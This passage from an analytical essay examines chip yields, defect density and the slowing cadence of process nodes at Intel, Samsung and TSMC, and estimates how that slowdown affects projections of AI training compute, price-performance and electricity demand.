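Smaller gains in transistor density leave less room for extra defects at a new node. The 8-square-centimetre chip, made at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, might move to a new node with 0.2. If the new node doubles transistor density, the chip shrinks to 4 square centimetres, its yield stays at 45 percent and each wafer holds twice as many working chips. If transistor density rises only 1.2-fold, the yield falls to 26 percent and each wafer holds 28 working chips, compared with 40 on the old node. Buyers who care about cost would then do better to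 stay on the old node until the new one's defect rate falls.

Designers can make large chips more tolerant of defects by including spare circuits. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells the main version with only 132 switched on. If a chip can survive any one defect, its yield rises to $e^{-AD}(1+AD)$. For the large chip at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, this raises the yield from 45 to 81 percent, and being able to survive two defects raises it to 95 percent. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip that can survive two defects still has a yield of only 24 percent. Real chips gain less, because some defects hit shared circuits that have no spare.

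Splitting the design into smaller dies saves more when defects are common. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, eight working dies of 1 square centimetre cost about $560, compared with $18,500 for a single large chip. The manufacturer must test the dies before joining them, because all eight would work only 1.8 percent of the time if untested. It must also pay for the packaging, and moving data between dies uses extra power. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre the saving is much smaller, $375 against $756, and packaging costs could cancel much of it.

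### Intel's 10 nanometres and Samsung's 3

Intel tried to increase density 2.7-fold at 10 nanometres before EUV machines were ready for production. With older machines, its engineers needed as many as five or six exposures for some features, and each exposure had to line up with the others. They also replaced copper with cobalt in some of the thinnest wires. To save area, they placed contacts directly above the active part of the transistor. This is difficult because, according to IEEE's description, it requires two separate masks and etching steps, and each step must etch through one material while leaving its neighbour intact.

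If four new techniques each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four will be ready is 41 percent. Intel's techniques were not all ready on time, and the node reached volume production three years late. Bob Swan, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2019 that the company had set a more aggressive goal just as progress was getting harder.

The delay was caused by poor yield, not a physical limit, since TSMC's N7 reached a similar density, also without EUV. TSMC had taken two smaller steps, with N10 first, so its engineers could solve some of the problems before facing the rest.

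Samsung changed less at its 3-nanometre node but still had problems. In June 2022 it became the first company to begin production with gate-all-around transistors, about three and a half years before TSMC. The first product was a cryptocurrency-mining chip for the Chinese company MicroBT, according to *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. Samsung didn't publish its yields. Press reports put them at 10 to 20 percent early on, and at around 20 percent in 2024 for the second version of the node, though it's rarely clear which chip such leaked figures refer to.

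Mining chips suit a new process because they are small, and a small chip is less likely to contain a defect. At two defects per square centimetre, 67 percent of chips measuring 0.2 square centimetres would work, but only 14 percent of phone processors would. A company can therefore announce production well before it can make the chips that most customers want. Samsung's own 3-nanometre phone processor wasn't ready for its main phones in early 2025 and first appeared in a folding model that summer. Samsung gained very little from being first with the new transistor, and the big customers for phone and AI chips mostly stayed with TSMC.

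### Yields in late 2026

Intel again made two major changes at once with 18A, which introduced gate-all-around transistors and power delivery from the back of the chip. It had planned to use them first in its 20A node but cancelled that node in 2024. In June 2026, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted that 18A was delayed partly because the company took too big a step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026).

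The yield has since improved. In July, Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026) covered a report that Intel had made yields more consistent between wafers. In November, Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026) put the yield at 70 percent, a figure from Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) notes that Tan didn't explain whether this counts all working chips or only those good enough to sell. His figure deserves more weight than the 85 percent in TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026), which was a rumour from July.

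If the 70 percent yield refers to dies of about 1 square centimetre, it implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 6 percent of chips measuring 8 square centimetres would work. Intel avoids the problem in its newest server processor by spreading 288 cores over a dozen small dies. But a customer who wanted to make a large AI chip on 18A would need to include spare circuits, use smaller dies or wait for the defect rate to fall.

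Intel's next node, 14A, seems to be going better. Zinsner said in June that it was ahead of where 18A had been at the same stage, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes him as saying that Intel had not seen such performance since 22 nanometres. These remarks are encouraging but far from conclusive, because Zinsner is trying to win customers.

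TSMC doesn't publish a yield for N2. At a conference in April 2025, it showed a chart on which N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 or N7 at the same point before production. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026, customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for N3 at the same stage. The number of designs measures demand, not yield, but companies probably wouldn't commit to so many if early wafers were disappointing.

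### Predictions that scaling would end

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that conventional transistors could not work with channels much shorter than a quarter of a micrometre. Channels are now less than a tenth of that length. They had assumed the materials and flat shape of the transistors they knew, and engineers later changed both. Many forecasts failed in the same way, because forecasters assumed that a real limit on one design applied to all designs.

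Later forecasts are harder to score. The last international roadmap put the end of traditional shrinking in 2021, and *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the roadmap's successor had moved the date to about 2024. Until then, under the newer forecast, chips would keep getting cheaper through simultaneous reductions in gate pitch, wire pitch and cell height. TSMC has kept raising density since 2024, so the headline was wrong. But the gate pitch has almost stopped shrinking, from 45 nanometres at N3 to a planned 42 at A10, and transistors appear to have stopped getting cheaper. The forecast was largely right about the method of shrinking and the cost, although both began to change somewhat earlier than it said.

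The prediction that voltage could not keep falling came true most clearly. That limit depends on temperature and applies to every ordinary transistor, so a new transistor shape or insulator could not remove it.

Forecasts of new technology have also often been too optimistic. EUV was on the industry's roadmaps from 2001, but the first commercial chips made with it arrived only in 2019, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In its 2023 roadmap update, IEEE predicted that chipmakers would start switching from shrinking transistors to stacking them in 2028, but imec now expects the first stacked transistors around 2033.

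Ghani and Ranade conclude from past successes that there is no reason to expect progress to stop. Those successes suggest that engineers will find another workable transistor, but not that it will arrive on time. A7 looks like the riskiest node on imec's roadmap, because chipmakers may have to introduce stacked transistors there together with better cooling and power delivery from the back of the chip. Stacking also adds many critical printing steps. IEEE calculates that defects per step would have to fall about tenfold with each node, but they now fall by 20 percent at most. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take ten nodes. Smaller dies would ease that requirement, but a company that made all of A7's changes at once would still be taking the kind of risk Intel took at 10 nanometres.

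## What the cadence implies for projections of AI training compute

If new nodes arrive late or add little density, AI developers will have less computing power than they would otherwise. Over five years, though, the loss is small compared with the recent growth in spending. The loss would matter more if spending slowed or if electricity ran short, because new nodes still save a lot of electricity.

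### From one chip to a training run

The computing that goes into a model is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, can perform 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). It is about half as fast at 16 bits. About 14,000 of these chips, running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform $10^{26}$ operations. The same run would take about 1.5 million of Nvidia's P100 chips from 2016.

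The speed of a single chip breaks down further:

$$\text{operations per second} = \text{density} \times \text{silicon area} \times \text{clock speed} \times \text{operations per transistor per cycle}$$

The last term depends on the chip's architecture and its number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that using fewer bits makes each number less precise but takes less storage and computation. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Electricity supply and cooling also limit how many operations a chip can perform each second.

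A new node raises density and cuts the energy each operation needs. It has no direct effect on silicon area, number format or the length of a training run.

### Nvidia's chips from 2016 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

Part of the gain comes from the GB300 having 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100. By Nvidia's figures, the P100 has 15.3 billion and the GB300 has 208 billion, spread over two dies in one package. The P100 die measures 6.1 square centimetres, and each GB300 die measures about 8, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. The table splits the 200-fold gain into its sources, and the last column converts each factor into doublings, which can be added.

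| Source of the gain | Approximate factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Silicon area | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Clock speed | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Extra-fast 4-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Architecture and everything else | 7 | 2.9 |
| Total | 200 | 7.6 |

Density accounted for about 31 percent of the doublings. The architecture factor is what remains after the others, so any errors in them also affect it.

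Most of that remainder comes from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. Each of the first tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third grid in one cycle, which would take an ordinary core 64 cycles. Training consists mostly of this kind of arithmetic, so Nvidia could devote more of the chip to it and less to general-purpose circuits.

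The 4-bit entry reflects Epoch AI's measure of performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore scores the same at both lengths. The B300, which is the GB300's processor in a different server, scores higher at 4 bits because it is 3.1 times as fast there as at 8 bits, rather than the usual two. The 200-fold figure appears to include this extra gain. A developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits would see a gain closer to 130-fold by the same measure.

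Smaller transistors also use less power, so counting density alone understates their contribution. Nvidia rates the P100 at 300 watts, and Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at 1,100. The B300 has 13.6 times as many transistors but draws 3.7 times the power, so each transistor uses about a quarter as much. If each still used as much power as in the P100, the B300 would draw about 4 kilowatts and be far harder to cool.

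For a buyer on a fixed budget, smaller transistors contributed less. With 13.6 times as many transistors at 5.5 times the price, a dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors as in 2016. The rest of the 37-fold gain, a factor of 15, came from getting more work out of each transistor. The total gain averages 49 percent a year over nine years, and would have averaged 35 percent if the number of transistors per dollar had not risen.

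Nvidia's latest gains in performance per dollar came without a new full node. TSMC makes both the H100 of 2022 and the GB300 on versions of N5, yet the GB300 offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar at late-2025 prices. Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, use N3, which entered production at the end of 2022. AI chips therefore trail the leading node by several years, and the small density gains at N2 and A14 have not yet affected them.

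### How fast training compute is growing

Most of the trend estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The figure for the length of training runs comes from Epoch AI's earlier work.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Measured since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | – |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2020 |
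| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | 2023 |

The figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. Growth in spending accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3 doublings in compute each year, or more than three-quarters. Utilisation has made little difference, growing about 1.1-fold a year according to Epoch AI, whose estimate is based on only 22 models.

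Training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as the computing power of chips sold, because the largest run's share of the world's computing power would double every year. There is still some room for growth, since the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is probably under 30 percent, according to a summary of Epoch AI's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But a 30 percent share that doubled every year would reach the whole supply in less than two years. Developers can also shift computing power to training from other work, which would let the trend last longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will gain share for a few years, after which further scaling would need an economic transformation.

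Longer training runs are also close to a limit. A developer who starts a run is largely committed to the chips, algorithms and budget of that date. If these improve together at a rate $g$, a run of length $t$ that must finish on a fixed date delivers useful computing in proportion to

$$t\,e^{-gt},$$

which is largest when $t = 1/g$. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, which in this simplified model corresponds to a combined improvement of 3.8-fold a year. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

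### Why estimates of price-performance differ

Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year is higher than its previous estimates, which were around 30 percent (Rahman, 2024) and later 37 percent.

The methods differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. The older method, which Epoch AI describes on its hardware prices page, tracks leading chips as they are released. It divides the launch price of an eight-chip server by eight, so it includes the cost of connecting the chips. The new method covers the chips bought each quarter, weights them by sales, and excludes the cost of the server. It also uses the GB300's 4-bit speed.

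The new series covers only three years. Price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about 100 percent a year as buyers moved from the H100 to newer chips. A three-year average that includes one big jump is a poor guide to the next five years. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 36 to 66 percent, which just includes the older figure of 37 percent.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied a much longer period, from 2007 to 2025, and found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41 percent a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips. For the fastest chip of each year, performance grew by 69 percent a year and price by 23 percent, so performance per dollar grew by about 37 percent. A long-run rate of around 40 percent a year seems the safest starting point for a forecast.

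All these figures depend on what the seller charges as well as on technology. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and by that measure the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, whose price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, price-performance could jump without any improvement in the chips.

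### Anthropic's lower figures

Estimates of training compute are less certain than those of chip sales, because AI companies rarely disclose how much they use. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

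The figure includes the later reinforcement-learning stage, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate of the computing power behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

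Kaplan's statement may not change the growth rate. If every estimate since 2020 were three times too high, training compute would still have grown 5-fold a year. But if the early estimates were right and only those for 2026 were three times too high, the true rate would be $5/3^{1/6}$, or about 4.2-fold a year. The correction may apply mainly to Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

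A slower cadence limits only one of the sources of AI progress, which matters to anyone who uses training compute to predict what AI will be able to do. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would occupy only about 2 percent of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress. For instance, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

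### Five more years of new nodes

Suppose that everything except the nodes stays the same for five years. If density doubles every two years, as it did at Intel in the 1990s, it grows by a factor of $2^{5/2}$, or 5.7. If a new node arrives every 2.5 years and each one raises density by a factor of 1.2, density grows by a factor of $1.2^2$, or 1.4. If no new nodes arrive, density stays the same.

With A14's power saving of 25 to 30 percent, the same electricity supports 1.33 to 1.43 times as much computing, and two such nodes in a row would support 1.8 to 2.0 times as much. The table's faster path is based on an assumed 30 percent saving every two years.

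| Path over five years | Computing per area of silicon | Computing per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Density doubles every two years | 5.7× | 2.4× |
| Density step of 1.2 every 2.5 years | 1.4× | 1.8–2.0× |
| No new nodes | 1× | 1× |

The slowdown so far has held back transistor density a great deal but energy efficiency only a little. If new nodes stopped altogether, the further loss would be larger in energy efficiency than in density. A forecast based only on transistor density would therefore overstate the harm from the slowdown and understate the harm from a halt.

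AI chips should do slightly better than the middle row suggests, because they are still catching up to the newest process nodes. A chipmaker that moved from N5 to A14 over the five years would also get the gains from N3 and N2. Based on whole-chip figures, density would rise by a factor of 1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2, or about 1.8.

Spending growth is far larger than any of these factors. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, they would be 525 times higher after five years, and a run that now costs $100 million would cost over $50 billion. At that rate, spending growth would match the 1.4-fold gain in density in less than four months.

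The next table shows how much later developers would reach a given amount of training compute if growth in compute from all other sources had to make up for the lost gains.

| Growth from other sources | Density gain of 1.4× instead of 5.7× | No density gain instead of 1.4× | No energy gain instead of 1.8–2.0× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 10 months | 3 months | 4–5 months |
| 2.5× a year | 18 months | 5 months | 8–9 months |
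| 1.5× a year | 40 months | 11 months | 17–21 months |

The cadence matters most if the boom ends. At recent growth rates, losing two nodes would set developers back by less than half a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year from other sources, the same loss could set them back by more than a year and a half.

Spending may well slow within five years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to exceed what their operations brought in. The companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders will eventually want to see profits.

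### Money, wafers, memory or power

The value of a new node depends on what is in short supply. The table assumes two nodes like A14 over five years.

| What limits AI computing | What a new node improves | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Money for chips | Cost per transistor | 1.04–1.13× |
| Wafers | Density | 1.4× |
| Space in the package | Density | 1.4× |
| Memory | Very little | about 1× |
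| Electricity | Energy per operation | 1.8–2.0× |

The first row assumes that each node makes transistors 2 to 6 percent cheaper, the saving that A14 would bring if wafer costs rose only moderately. So when money limits training compute, new nodes barely help unless they also cut electricity costs significantly.

According to C. C. Wei, wafers were the tightest limit at the start of 2026, and their supply can't grow quickly because fabs take years to build. TSMC's January forecast also suggests slower growth in computing power. If its revenue from AI accelerators rises 55 to 60 percent a year, and a dollar buys 37 to 49 percent more performance each year, the total computing power of new chips grows 2.1 to 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This is probably a low estimate, because TSMC has since become more optimistic about demand.

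Packaging limits how much silicon a company can combine into one product. TSMC plans to make packages 2.5 times as large, which will give each product more computing power. But if wafers are scarce, making packages larger means making fewer of them, and total computing power stays the same.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, is harder to improve with better logic chips. AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of separate memory chips beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest chip of each year, 16-bit speed grew by 69 percent a year while memory bandwidth grew by only 30 percent. If the processor has to wait for data, utilisation falls, and a denser logic node makes the imbalance worse. To compensate, buyers are already spending a larger share on high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI estimates rose from 52 percent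 of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

Electricity looks like the tightest limit over the next five years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* describes the trend before Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate while total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use would grow about 1.8-fold a year, or 18-fold in five years. Epoch AI says AI already draws tens of gigawatts. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would need about 550 by 2031, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States.

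Without new nodes, the same computing power would take about 1,000 gigawatts. Neither figure is a plausible forecast for 2031, so computing power will probably grow more slowly than 2.5-fold a year well before then. In that case, a company with a fixed supply of electricity could use almost all of the energy saved by each new node for extra computing. It would get nearly twice as much computing from two new nodes, as long as it could afford to replace its chips.

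How soon this happens depends on how fast companies can build power plants and data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, roughly as long as a fab. Since August 2024 the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, so construction has not yet held back the largest sites.

### Earlier forecasts of AI hardware

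Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known forecasts in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32 percent a year, and eventually level off. Over six years that is a 5.3-fold increase, compared with 6.6-fold at 37 percent a year and 7.8-fold at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The assumption was a little too cautious, but much closer than the spending forecast. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold growth a year means doubling every seven months.

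In a 2022 study published by Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics processors. For the 26 processors that researchers had used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew by 40 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues later found almost the same rate with data up to 2025.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made a bolder forecast later that year in *Predicting GPU Performance*. They explained past progress with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores, and assumed that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Their model implied that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, with chips reaching between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ single-precision (32-bit) operations a second.

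It is too early to judge the predicted date, but the predicted ceiling is already less useful than it looked. The ordinary 32-bit circuits on Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform just under $10^{14}$ operations per second. Their tensor cores reach about $10^{15}$ by storing each number slightly less precisely, and go well beyond that at 16 or 8 bits. The model held the design of a core fixed, much as early forecasts of the end of scaling held the shape of a transistor fixed.

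Chips have gone from 32-bit number formats to 4-bit ones, and only two more halvings would take them to a single bit, so smaller formats can't keep supplying such gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise forecasts that treat this shift as steady progress, saying that doing so can nearly double the apparent growth rate. Tensor cores were also largely a one-time change. A forecaster who extends the 40 percent trend to 2031 is therefore assuming that designers will find new improvements of similar size, even as density contributes less.

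### Could AI speed up the nodes themselves?

AI might make chip research cheaper, faster or both. In the interval model, halving the development cost $F$ shortens the best interval between nodes by about 29 percent, from three years to 2.1. Chipmakers could instead keep the same cadence and aim for larger density steps. Either way, the gains from AI would have to be large, because doubling research productivity once would offset only about ten years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

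Much of the work on a node is experiments on real wafers, and a wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. AI can't make an etching machine run much faster, but it could help engineers choose better experiments. In Scherer's example, engineers test ten possible solutions one at a time. Raising each one's chance of working from 20 to 40 percent would cut the average time from 4.5 months to 2.5, and the expected cost by the same proportion.

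Fab construction time delays the first benefits but doesn't set the cadence. A company can start building before the process is ready, as TSMC has done for A14, and can have several fabs under construction at once. It can also convert old fabs, since most tools carry over from one generation to the next. However, if AI shortened development to less than the two or three years that construction takes, the company would have to start building before it knew exactly which machines the process needed.

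Better yields would help sooner, because they require no new construction. Raising a yield from 70 to 90 percent produces 29 percent more working chips from the same wafers, a bigger gain than A14's increase in density. Yields on TSMC's mature nodes have less room to improve, so the benefit would be greatest at companies such as Intel and during the first years of a new node.

Chip designs and algorithms can change faster than process nodes. A new chip architecture usually takes two or three years, while a better algorithm can be in use within weeks. McCandlish expects AI progress to accelerate as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Wei estimates that a node takes five to seven years from the start of development to the end of its production ramp, so a node begun in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Even if AI cut that time by a third,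 the node would finish between 2030 and 2032, too late to add much to training compute within a five-year forecast.
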